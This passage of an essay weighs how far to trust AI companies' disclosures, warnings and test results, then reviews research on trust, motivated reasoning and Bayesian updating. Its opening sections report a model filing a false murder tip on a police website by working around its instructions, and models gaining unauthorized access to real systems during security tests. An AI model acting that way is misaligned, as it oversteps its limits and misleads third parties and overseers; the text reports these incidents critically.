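Anthropic made admissions of this kind on October 9, 2026, when it reported that its models had taken unintended actions on other people's websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) adds that the model's instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting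 forms.

Anthropic wants to sell AI agents, so it had little to gain by reporting that one of them sent the police a false tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They also found the tip in their own records, where the site had marked it as spam. Ruth, who gives every company report an even chance of being true, could therefore accept this one without trusting Anthropic. If she still refused, her rule of discounting everything the company publishes would be a mistake, however sensible it is for test scores.

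Other parts of the same report deserve less weight. Anthropic described most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That is the company's own interpretation, and harsher words could describe a false statement to the police. Anthropic also said that it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely, but customers will want to hear that, and outsiders can't easily check it.

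The report also doesn't prove that Anthropic is unusually candid. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, said that disclosing such incidents was "not optional". Legal pressure makes the report weaker evidence of good character, but probably makes its facts more reliable, since misleading a regulator is risky.

Admissions also reveal little about the incidents a company has not disclosed. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays reporting by Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behavior. Many were not yet public. Some came from deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and most had caused no known harm. With the figures above, a company that admits a fifth of its incidents stays silent 80 percent of the time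 after an incident and 99 percent of the time otherwise, so its silence should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of an incident only from 30 percent to about 26.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

Critics reply that a company's warnings about AI often don't go against its interests. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that predictions of extinction also advertise how extraordinary the technology is. Brennan (2026) reports a similar view in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*, in which Irish experts questioned the evidence that advanced AI could escape human control. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI* quotes the analyst Harrison Rolfes, who thinks that calls for caution help the companies win over investors before they sell shares, and give large firms that present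 themselves as safe an advantage over smaller rivals.

*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, in The Straits Times, describes how OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous. The company later released it, and little happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. The article compares this with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to let only a few vetted companies use its Mythos model. Claims like these can be true even if they help sell a product, and the article acknowledges that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems.

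If warnings help a company sell its products, it has a reason to publish them even when they are false. Suppose it would warn that its model is dangerously powerful in 60 percent of cases where this is true and 20 percent of cases where it is false. The warning is then three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 30 percent to 56 percent. It is much weaker evidence than an embarrassing admission, for which the ratio is 20.

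The critics' argument is strongest for warnings about how powerful models are and weakest for reports of blunders. Reporting that Haiku 4.5 sent the police a tip that ended up as spam would not help sell the model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers the company's July 30 disclosure that several models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. This case is harder to classify because it was embarrassing but also showed that the models could break into systems. A reader might give a lot of weight to the company's account of the break-ins themselves, which the victims could confirm, and less to its account of how capable the models must have been to carry them out.

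The Straits Times article raises a subtler objection. Research since the 1940s has found that people who admit the weaknesses of their own argument persuade educated or skeptical audiences better, so a company might admit small faults to win trust for larger claims. Those admissions would still have to be true, because a false one that the police could check would ruin the effect. But the objection does undermine the inference from "this company admitted a mistake" to "its test scores must be honest". Someone who accepts that Claude sent the false tip has no reason to give much more weight to Anthropic's next benchmark.

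### How outside testing changes the calculation

A reader who suspects a company's motives can rely on an outside tester instead. If a tester passes nine in ten safe models and only one in ten unsafe ones, a safe model is nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the reader's confidence that a model is safe from 30 percent to 79 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on the company's honesty, provided that the company cannot influence the test or decide whether the result is published.

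A passed safety test is much weaker evidence if the company can choose which results to publish. Suppose it hires three testers, each with a 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe model, and publishes only the best result. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least one test, but an unsafe model will too about 27 percent of the time, because its chance of failing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The published pass is therefore only about 3.7 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A reader who was 30 percent confident that the model was safe should raise that to only 61 percent, even though every tester was honest and competent and the published result was true.

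According to Báo Quảng Ninh, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said that AI companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors themselves rather than accept more government oversight. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

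Outside checks already exist in several forms. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could finish its tests. A rival has reason to find faults, although both companies would suffer if the public came to see all AI as unsafe. Access was also limited, and Anthropic had to leave out OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model because Anthropic's testing tools didn't work with it. The British government's AI Security Institute has no product to sell. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulating how models might behave when they help with research inside an AI company. The institute does this work with Anthropic, so it too depends on a company for access.

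Independent evaluators aren't necessarily competent. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in tests that an outside partner had built for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Axios attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

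A reader who trusts science can still trust a tester's motives but doubt its methods, or trust both but doubt that the company let it see enough.

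## Does distrust lead people to reject findings, or does disliking a finding lead to distrust?

If a survey found that people who distrust AI researchers are the least likely to believe that AI can find flaws in software, there would be at least three possible reasons.

Distrust may lead people to reject findings. Ruth has a low opinion of AI companies, so she gives their reports no weight. Rejecting a finding may also lead to distrust. Nadia, a translator, reads that a chatbot translates contracts as accurately as professionals do. She has corrected too many bad machine translations to believe it, so she concludes that the researchers who published the claim are careless. Or a general attitude toward AI may cause both the distrust and the rejection. Tom dislikes AI, so when an interviewer asks him whether AI can find software flaws and whether AI researchers are honest, he says no to both.

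An interviewer who met all three afterwards would record low trust and low belief for each. But a campaign to raise trust in researchers would affect them very differently. It could change Ruth's mind. Nadia's trust might rise until she read another report she couldn't believe. Tom probably wouldn't change his mind, because his answer about researchers only expresses his dislike of AI.

### The debate over genetically modified food

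Researchers have studied this question longest with older technologies, such as genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered. People who trusted the regulation of GM food saw less risk in it and found it more acceptable. In a 2002 study of attitudes to food technologies, J. Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer questioned whether trust caused this acceptance. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, then used three sets of data on the British public to compare two explanations, that trust was a cause of acceptance or that it was an expression of it. They concluded that trust was an expression of how acceptable people found GM food. A general feeling of liking or disliking accounted for much of what trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability had in common.

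Researchers can compare explanations like these by looking at which correlations disappear when they compare similar people. Suppose that trust lowers perceived risk (a correlation of −0.6), and that lower perceived risk makes the food more acceptable (−0.7). Now suppose instead that people's overall view of the food shapes both their trust (0.6) and the risk they see (−0.7). The two explanations predict different patterns:

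| Correlation | If trust comes first | If attitude comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and perceived risk | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| The same, among people who find the food equally acceptable | −0.47 | 0 |
| Trust and acceptability | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| The same, among people who see equal risk | 0 | 0.47 |

The patterns are easy to tell apart, but a result like the right-hand column would not rule out every trust-first explanation. People might dislike GM food because they distrust those who promote it, and then see more risk in it because they dislike it. Distrust would come first, yet every number in the right-hand column would be the same. Correlations from a single round of interviews cannot show whether distrust causes dislike or the reverse.

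The GM result may not fully apply to AI, because it concerns trust in the regulation of one technology. That kind of trust is close to being an opinion of the technology, so dislike could easily influence it. General trust in science also covers astronomers and doctors, so a dislike of chatbots should affect it much less. The attitude-first explanation is therefore more plausible for trust in AI researchers than for trust in scientists as a whole.

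The other reason is that people who like AI should see more benefit and less risk in it, and people who dislike it should see the reverse. In the Wisconsin survey, people with more regard for science expected much more benefit from AI but saw about as much risk as others did, so their regard for science can't simply be a liking for AI.

### Unwelcome findings can lower trust in science

Experiments can show whether rejecting a finding ever comes before distrust, because researchers can randomly assign which finding each person reads. In an experiment published in 2010, the psychologist Geoffrey Munro recruited people who either believed or disbelieved the stereotype that homosexuality is linked to mental illness. Each participant read six short research summaries, which either all supported the stereotype or all failed to support it (Munro, 2011, *Falling on deaf ears*). The summaries left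 out the methods, so participants couldn't look for flaws in them. Munro then asked participants whether scientific methods could answer the question of a link at all.

People who read summaries that contradicted their belief were more likely to say that science could not answer the question than people who read summaries that agreed with them, or people in a control group. They also became more doubtful that science could settle unrelated questions, including whether spanking works, how herbal supplements affect health, and whether star signs are linked to personality. Munro calls this response "scientific impotence". It differs from Ruth's kind of distrust because a person can believe that scientists are honest and still think they cannot answer a question.

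Someone who says that no one can measure how dangerous AI is may be making the same excuse, or may have a point, because forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check. Munro could tell that his participants were making an excuse, at least on average, because their opinion of the method depended on which answer it had given. An interviewer who hears the same remark about AI cannot make that comparison.

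In *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues report five experiments with 7,040 American adults. In the largest experiment, about half of the 3,222 participants read a summary of research that found either liberals or conservatives to be more intolerant. The two versions were identical except that the researchers had swapped the words "liberals" and "conservatives". Participants then rated critical comments and said how far they agreed that science is the most reliable way to understand the world and that people should trust it.

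The table shows how much answers on seven-point scales differed between people who read that their own side was more intolerant and people who read that the other side was. The figures are estimates for people moderately to the left or right of the center of the political scale.

| Response | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| The writing is confusing | +0.55 | +1.53 |
| Research cannot answer such a question | +0.67 | +1.91 |
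| Personal experience is a better guide | +0.46 | +2.16 |
| Trust in science in general | −0.17 | −0.50 |

Readers were randomly assigned a version, so the finding must have caused the difference in trust. This is clear evidence that rejection can come before distrust. The effect on trust was small, though, between a quarter and a third the size of the effect on the other responses. People answered the questions minutes after reading something that annoyed them, and Clark and colleagues did not follow up, so nobody knows whether trust was still lower a week later. They also say they do not understand why the effects varied so much between materials. In their first two studies, the evidence that offense makes people find a text confusing was weak and mixed.

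The drop in trust could come from surprise as well as offense. A conservative who has long thought liberals less tolerant will find the opposite result both surprising and unpleasant, and may reasonably think less of researchers who report it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that prior beliefs are a persistent problem for this kind of research. They tried to reduce the problem by asking about things that did not differ between versions, such as how clear the writing was. That helps, but a reader who finds the conclusion unlikely may sincerely suspect that she has misunderstood the text.

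In their last experiment, with 2,020 people, those whose own side came out badly agreed more that the finding was preposterous and also that it was old news. Surprise can explain the first complaint but hardly the second. The increase for "old news" was 0.33 points among liberals and 0.30 among conservatives, while for "preposterous" it was 0.68 and 1.78. For another finding in the same experiment, that people benefit more from male mentors, the effect on "old news" was negligible. So something besides surprise probably contributed, but it may have contributed less than surprise did. The experiment doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because each participant rated only one complaint from each contradictory pair about a given finding.

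How far this applies to AI depends on how strongly people feel about a finding. Findings about political intolerance bear on people's opinion of themselves, and few AI findings do. Omar, who fears for his programming job, might respond to an AI's strong test score much as Clark's conservatives responded to an insulting finding. Someone with no stake in the matter probably would not. Separating the effect of Omar's wishes from that of his prior beliefs requires experiments designed for the purpose.

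### Trust can fall without any bias

The calculations so far assumed that a reader's opinion of a source stays fixed while the reader considers its report. In practice, readers also judge a source by what it reports. You may believe a stranger who says it is raining in the next town, but if he says the town has vanished, you will probably trust him less.

Suppose that a source is reliable with probability *r*, in which case it asserts a claim only if the claim is true. Otherwise the source is unreliable and asserts the claim with probability *q*, whether or not it is true. A reader whose prior belief in the claim is *p* can hear the report in two ways. Either the claim is true and the source is reliable, which has a probability of *pr*, or the source is unreliable and happens to make the claim, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)*q*. Bayesian updating then gives

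belief after the report = *p*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*) / (*pr* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

trust after the report = *rp* / (*pr* + (1 − *r*)*q*)

The second line is the share of the total that comes from a reliable source. Two readers might both think that a laboratory is 70 percent likely to be reliable and that an unreliable laboratory would have a 50 percent chance of making this claim (*q* = 0.5). One doubts the claim beforehand and the other leans towards it.

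| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Trust in the laboratory before | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Belief in the claim after | 59 percent | 89 percent |
| Trust in the laboratory after | 48 percent | 74 percent |

Neither reader is biased or cares whether the claim is true. The report raised the doubter's belief in the claim from 20 to 59 percent, yet the doubter ended up trusting the laboratory less. So falling trust is not a sign that someone has refused to consider the evidence. Anyone who surveyed both readers afterwards would find that the one with less trust also believed the claim less, and might conclude that distrust had caused the doubt, even though both began with the same trust.

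The difference in trust then affects how the two readers respond to later findings. Suppose the laboratory publishes another report, on a subject where both readers start at 50 percent. The doubter now moves to 74 percent and the believer to 87. Before the first report, both would have moved to 85. The readers originally disagreed only on the merits, but the later 13-point gap comes from their difference in trust. The same person can therefore first distrust a source because they rejected its finding, then reject later findings because they distrust the source, and a survey might reach them at either stage.

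In these formulas, trust falls whenever *p* is smaller than *q*, meaning the reader thinks the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. Suppose an unreliable AI company would boast about its new model nine times in ten. After hearing the boast, even the believer, who thought it 60 percent likely to be true, trusts the company less (61 percent instead of 70), though she becomes more confident that the boast is true. If an unreliable company would make an embarrassing admission only one time in twenty, hearing one raises the doubter's trust from 70 to 90 percent, even though he thought the admitted incident unlikely.

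Trust is also easier to lose than to gain in this example. The doubter's trust fell by 22 points because he heard something he thought 20 percent likely, while a reader who thought the same claim 80 percent likely would gain only 9 points. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, describe a similar imbalance that Paul Slovic found in 1993. Bad news about nuclear energy affected people's reported trust much more than good news did. Slovic's result may have other causes, but the arithmetic shows that bad news can weigh more even when people are rational.

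People seem to judge a claim partly by who makes it, and a speaker partly by what they say. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports online experiments that tested both effects. In one example, a man named Michael says that a good remedy for a severe cough is either plenty to drink or valium. He was described as a clinical nurse specialist in some versions and a drug addict in others. Some participants rated how convincing the claim was, and others rated Michael. Participants gave a claim more or less weight depending on who made it, and they thought less of a speaker who said something unexpected. The experiments were small, with 99 and 131 people in the first pair, and Michael was a stranger with no track record.

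One surprising claim should do little to reduce trust in a source with a long record of being right. A reader who is 99 percent sure that a source is reliable, and hears it make a claim she thought 20 percent likely, remains about 98 percent sure. By the same reasoning, surprising news about AI should barely change most people's trust in science as a whole, which is based on vaccines, eclipse predictions and much else. It could easily change their trust in AI researchers, about whom many Americans have no firm opinion. If people do reject AI findings first and lose trust afterwards, they should mainly lose trust in the AI field and in companies.

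### Learning from scientists and about them

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of learning in one experiment. Campaigners often tell people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In the experiment, 2,545 Americans imagined that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent agreed. At each level, they rated how likely human-caused climate change was, how skilled the scientists on each side were, and how likely those scientists were to state a view regardless of the evidence.

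In the control group of 847 people, moving from 50 to 99 percent agreement among scientists raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 12 points out of 100. It also raised the agreeing scientists' perceived skill by about 7 points and their perceived bias by about 5. Both increases make sense, since near-total agreement can come from skill at finding the truth or from a shared bias.

Orchinik and colleagues estimated that 45 percent of the effect on belief passed through people's opinions of the scientists, mainly of their skill. The figure was 40 percent in a second sample and 9 percent in a third, so the true share is very uncertain. The estimate also assumes that opinions of scientists change belief in climate change and not the reverse. Participants gave both ratings in the same sitting, and someone who has just become more convinced of climate change may rate the scientists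 who agree with her as more skilled.

For that reason the rest of the experiment is more informative. The team gave randomly chosen participants a paragraph about the long history of climate science. The paragraph raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by about 2 points and belief in climate change by 2.4 points, on top of the effect of agreement. This is evidence that improving people's opinion of scientists can change what they believe, as the distrust-first explanation requires. But both effects are small, and the paragraph may also have persuaded some people directly. Another paragraph, about the safeguards against bias in climate science, hardly changed perceived bias and had no clear effect on belief.

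People's prior trust in university scientists did not detectably predict how much their belief changed from one level of agreement to the next, whereas changes in their opinion of climate scientists did. This is consistent with the experiments on vaccination and masks that raised general trust in science without changing people's intentions. Trust in the particular people making a claim seems to matter more than trust in scientists in general, although an imagined survey of scientists is very different from a real report that threatens someone's livelihood.

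About a quarter of participants became *less* convinced as agreement grew. Some may have answered carelessly, but a careful person could respond the same way. Suppose two people both think a claim is 50 percent likely. One thinks the source is right eight times in ten, so a report supporting the claim raises her belief to 80 percent. The other suspects collusion and thinks the source is right only three times in ten, so the same report lowers his belief to 30 percent. Using a Bayesian model, Henderson and Gebharter conclude in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people can move apart on the same evidence even if their prior views never affect how they process it, provided that they start with different views of the source. Researchers therefore can't treat a split among people who read the same report as proof of motivated reasoning.

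### What "independently" means in a regression

Most of the evidence on trust and AI comes from surveys without random assignment. Researchers who use regression on such data often report that trust predicts some opinion "independently" of other factors. This means only that, among people who gave the same answers to the other questions, those with different levels of trust still tended to hold different opinions. It does not show that trust caused the difference, and people who gave the same answers may still have differed in what those questions were supposed to measure.

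Imagine a country where everyone is like Tom. Trust in researchers has no effect at all on whether people accept findings about AI. Their general attitude to AI does, and it also colors their trust. Put every measure on a scale where one unit is one standard deviation. Attitude has an effect of 0.6 on acceptance, and it correlates with trust at 0.5. A researcher asks about all three, but the attitude questions have a reliability of 0.7, which is common for a few survey questions. She includes attitude in her regression, expecting the coefficient for trust to be zero. Instead she gets

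false effect = 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.5² × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.825 ≈ 0.11

The error arises because the regression compares people with the same *recorded* attitude, which is partly noise. Two respondents might both choose the middle of the attitude scale, though one trusts researchers a lot and the other very little. Either person's real attitude could be somewhat higher or lower than the middle. Because trust and attitude are positively correlated in this country, the trusting person's real attitude is probably higher than the other's. She accepts more findings for that reason, but the regression attributes the difference to trust.

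The false effect would also be statistically significant. With 1,190 respondents, roughly the number in Palm and colleagues' regressions, the standard error (the margin of uncertainty) is about 0.027. The estimate is four times that, a result chance alone would produce less than once in ten thousand tries. A larger sample would make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 5,000 respondents, it would be about eight times its standard error. If the researcher measured attitude with one question instead of several, and that question had a reliability of 0.53 (about that of a single trust question), the false effect would grow to 0.16.

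Regression can also understate a real effect. Imagine a second country with the same correlations as the first, but where trust in researchers shapes people's attitude to AI, and attitude then determines which findings they accept. Raising everyone's trust by one standard deviation would raise acceptance by 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, but the researcher's regression again gives 0.11. The true effect is zero in the first country and 0.30 in the second, and she cannot tell from her data which country she is in.

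### Getting the order of events right

One remedy is to interview the same people more than once. Researchers could ask about trust and belief in January, before a laboratory publishes its report in April, and ask again in July. If distrust comes first, people with less trust in January should have changed their belief less by July than others who started with the same belief. If rejection comes first, those who doubted the claim in January should trust the laboratory less by July than others who started with the same trust. The doubter and the believer above would fit the second pattern, since both begin at 70 percent trust and six months later the doubter is at 48 percent and the believer at 74. If a general attitude drives both trust and belief, a person's attitude in January should predict changes in both, and trust should add nothing to the prediction once researchers have measured that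 attitude well.

In repeated interviews, people who distrust researchers are probably quicker to drop out. Also, if the January answers about belief are unreliable, January trust will seem to predict July belief for the same reason that it did in Tom's country. Still, repeated interviews would not always need a new survey. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks the same panel new questions about AI, and adding a few about trust in scientists would cost little.

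Another remedy is to measure trust long before the finding appears. Wellcome's interviewers, for example, asked about trust in science in 2025, the year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If researchers could find some of those respondents again and ask whether they believe the proof, they would know that the proof had not lowered anyone's recorded trust. But trust changes in the meantime, so the old answers would only roughly reflect how much people trusted scientists when the news came out, which would make any real effect of trust look smaller.

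Researchers can also use the reliability of the attitude questions to work out what the correlations would be without measurement error. In Tom's country, the recorded correlation between attitude and trust is 0.42. Dividing it by the square root of 0.7, the reliability of the questions, gives the true value of 0.5. The same correction raises the correlation between attitude and acceptance to 0.6, and the false effect of trust disappears.

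The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the researcher believed her attitude questions had a reliability of 0.8 when it was really 0.7, nearly half of the false effect would remain. Even highly reliable questions can measure the wrong attitude. Someone may like AI as entertainment and hate it as a rival at work, and five well-matched questions about entertainment would miss the attitude that determines how he reads a report about jobs.

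If trust was measured before a finding came out, the finding can't have caused the distrust, but an older attitude could have caused both the distrust and the rejection of the finding. A person who disliked computers in 2020 might for that reason have told an interviewer in 2025 that she had little faith in scientists, and dismissed the Riemann proof a year later. To rule that out, the researchers would also have needed to ask her about computers.

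## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from distrust of the source?

Measuring trust before a finding comes out can show that someone already distrusted scientists, but not why that person then dismissed the finding. Omar dismissed the company's report because he disliked its conclusion, and Ruth dismissed it because she distrusted its source. Psychologists have been trying to tell such people apart since the 1970s, and for a long time many thought they could.

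In the best-known attempt, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty and gave them two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better research and said its opinion had grown stronger. This looked like motivated reasoning, and many later experiments used a similar design.

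### Why the classic experiments fit every explanation

A student may think it 80 percent likely that the death penalty deters murder without wanting either answer to be true. If she starts out trusting the researchers on both sides equally, she should end up trusting those who disagree with her less than those who agree, just as the doubter in the earlier example lost trust in a laboratory whose claim seemed unlikely. A student who badly wants the death penalty to work could rate the researchers the same way, and so could one who has heard that its opponents do sloppy research. It is more difficult to explain why unbiased readers' opinions would harden, because two equally good studies with opposite results should cancel out. But people who trust the two studies differently can still move further apart in their opinions.

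Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, examine research on why Republicans are less likely than Democrats to believe that humans are causing climate change. The usual explanation is that people reject information that contradicts their existing beliefs. Druckman and McGrath argue that the findings are equally consistent with people trying to be accurate but differing in which evidence they find credible. They conclude that these studies cannot identify bias, not that bias is rare.

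Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, traced this problem to two popular experimental designs. In "outcome switching", researchers give everyone the same study but reverse its conclusion for a random half. In "party cues", they change which party backs a policy. Both designs use random assignment, but neither isolates the effect of what people want to believe. Reversing a conclusion makes it both less welcome and less probable to some readers, and naming the party behind a policy gives people information about the policy.

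The political scientist Andrew Little turned the complaint into a proof. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, modeled people who want to be right and also want to believe something pleasant. Every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", who has no such wish but holds different priors, and who would report the same belief after seeing any evidence. In a simple version, a man's wishes multiply the odds he gives a claim by a fixed amount *m*:

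odds he reports = *m* × prior odds × weight of the evidence

Suppose his prior odds are 3 to 7, a probability of 30 percent, and his dislike of the claim multiplies those odds by an *m* of one quarter. He reports 10 percent before seeing any evidence and 49 percent after a report with a weight of 9. Someone with no wishes about the claim who started at 10 percent would also go to 49. Multiplying by *m* has the same effect as having a lower prior, so no further evidence of this kind would distinguish the two men.

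Little's result also holds when people have beliefs about several things at once, including the source. Omar's unbiased equivalent would be a man who honestly thinks this company's claims on this subject are no more reliable than a coin toss. Little adds that the argument works in both directions, so a researcher who shows that unbiased people *could* have reacted in a certain way has not shown that the people in the study were unbiased.

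Those who still see evidence of bias can reply that motivated reasoning predicts a split between partisans even on new issues, where people have had no chance to form real priors. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, makes this argument on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. Testing new issues helps rule out priors about the issue itself, but is less effective at ruling out general ones, since a person who distrusts big business can form a view of a new industry within a minute of hearing about it. AI is fairly new to most people, yet Democrats and Republicans in the Wisconsin survey saw nearly the same risk in it. By Kahan's reasoning, that is a sign that party loyalty isn't yet biasing Americans' views of AI much, though fear for one's job might be.

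Kahan and his colleagues have also argued that people who reason well are better at defending what their group believes, so reasoning skill should make bias worse. *Bayesian or biased?*, also by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's beliefs after seeing evidence with what an unbiased Bayesian would believe. It found little sign that analytic thinking made political bias worse, and people who scored higher on analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer.

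### Switching the conclusion or the source

Outcome switching is still useful because it holds the source's reputation fixed. Ruth gives a company's report the same low weight whether it says the company's model passed a test or failed it, while Omar gives the two reports different weights. Clark and colleagues' experiment with findings on political intolerance used this design. The design does not account for differences in priors, but this matters less for people who think both results equally likely. Someone at 50 percent who thinks the source is as likely to err in one direction as the other should find both reports equally credible. Researchers could therefore analyze only people near 50 percent, but they would lose most of their sample, and those who remained would probably be the people who cared least.

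The opposite design gives everyone the same conclusion and varies who reports it. The claim, each person's prior and how much they want the claim to be true all stay fixed, so any difference in belief between two randomly assigned groups comes from the source. This is the most direct way to measure distrust, but it can't detect a wish that affects everyone's reading equally. It can also mislead, because the source may change what the finding means. For example, a low score for a company's own model is more convincing when the company publishes it than when a competitor does.

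Combining the two designs helps because each partly covers what the other misses. An experiment with two conclusions and two sources can show whether a person discounts everything from one source or only that source's bad news.

### Asking first and paying for accuracy

A researcher can also ask people for their prior and their view of the source before showing any evidence, then calculate what an unbiased person with those answers would believe after seeing it. Omar's answers imply that he should have moved from 30 percent to 79, but he stayed at 30, so they leave a gap of 49 points unexplained.

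But the calculation needs the right value for the source's reliability on this particular question. Omar could reasonably say that he trusts the company about most things but not about its own products. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out more generally that even if researchers know what someone believed before and after, they cannot check the change against the rules of probability without knowing how that person interpreted the evidence. The prior that people state may also reflect what they wish were true. Little and Nunnari regard a motive that affects only people's priors as nearly impossible to detect with any study design. They also think it does less harm in the long run, because people with different priors converge as evidence accumulates. Asking for a prior can also make people reluctant to move away from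 it, so it is worth leaving the question out for a random part of the sample.

Paying people for accurate answers holds the evidence and the source fixed and raises the price of wishful answers. Researchers usually pay by a rule that rewards honesty. If someone reports a probability *a*, then

payment if the claim is true = bonus × (1 − (1 − *a*)²)

payment if the claim is false = bonus × (1 − *a*²)

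A person who privately believes the probability is *p* loses bonus × (*p* − *a*)² on average by reporting *a* instead. If Omar privately believes 79 percent and reports 30, he expects to lose about 48 cents of a $2 bonus, which he may accept to annoy an AI company. If he has convinced himself that 30 is right, he expects to lose nothing. So payment can reveal answers people don't believe, but it is less likely to reveal self-deception. It can also hide distrust. Ruth knows that the researchers decide which answer counts as true. If she expects them to side with the company, she will report a high probability she doesn't believe to earn the bonus.

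An easier method is to ask people to be accurate. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook studied support for an energy law and found that an explicit inducement to form an "accurate" opinion changed how far people reasoned along party lines. That suggests a motive was influencing their reasoning. But people who are trying to be accurate also read more carefully, which can change their answers even if they had no preferred conclusion to begin with.

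### Changing what people want

In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must randomly vary people's wish to reach a particular conclusion. Merola argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

In 2014, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay came close to separating motivated reasoning from distrust of the source in their work on what they called "solution aversion". They gave Americans the same expert claim about climate change but paired it with either government regulation or a remedy friendlier to the free market. Republicans were more willing to accept the claim when the remedy was market-friendly. Because the claim was identical and the researchers assigned the remedies at random, differences in prior beliefs about the climate cannot explain the result. Kathleen Hall Jamieson expressed the same idea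 when she remarked that people often object to policies more than to findings.

Changing the proposed remedy might still have affected more than what people wanted to be true. A Republican who sees a climate claim next to a call for regulation may guess that an activist wrote it and trust it less for that reason, which would be distrust of the source. The researcher could check by asking readers who they think wrote the text, or by naming the same author in both versions.

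An equivalent study for AI would show people the same evidence that a model can do programmers' work, followed by either a plan to retrain and pay programmers who lose their jobs or a plan to let firms dismiss them. If Omar accepts the evidence with the first plan but not with the second, he wasn't objecting to the test.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told one group a fact relevant to a political opinion and then asked for their opinion. They asked another group what their opinion would be if the same fact were true. People should have less reason to resist a hypothetical, since accepting it commits them to nothing. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their opinions less when the fact was real, particularly when it was unfavorable to their side.

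This design has an important weakness here, because readers can doubt a fact but have no reason to doubt a hypothetical. Ruth would reason from "suppose the model can do a day's programming" but dismiss the same claim from a company. Distrust alone would therefore make her respond less to the real version. The extra resistance to unfavorable facts is a better sign of motivated reasoning, though people may also find unfavorable facts less probable.

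### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari's design relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the order in which people learn things should not affect their final beliefs. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a ballot measure is good policy. She learns that her party supports it, which doubles her odds, and then reads a criticism that halves them. She should be back at 50 percent. If knowing her party's view made her skip the criticism, she would stay at 67 percent. Had she read the criticism first, she could not have known that it was unwelcome, so she would have taken it into account and ended at 50 percent. A difference in final beliefs between the two orders is therefore a sign that people's wishes affect how they process evidence.

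The researchers recruited 1,500 Americans online, half Democrats and half Republicans, and asked how likely they were to vote for six real ballot measures. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some people Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Everyone also read a short reason for or against the measure.

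The results included all the usual signs that a researcher using the older methods would have taken as bias. People rated reasons that fitted their existing opinion about 10 points higher out of 100. Their own party's support for a measure raised their intention to vote for it by about 12 points, while a favorable reason raised it by about 5. But the cleaner test found no sign of bias, because the party's support had no greater effect when people learned of it first. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the data rule out anything above about one point.

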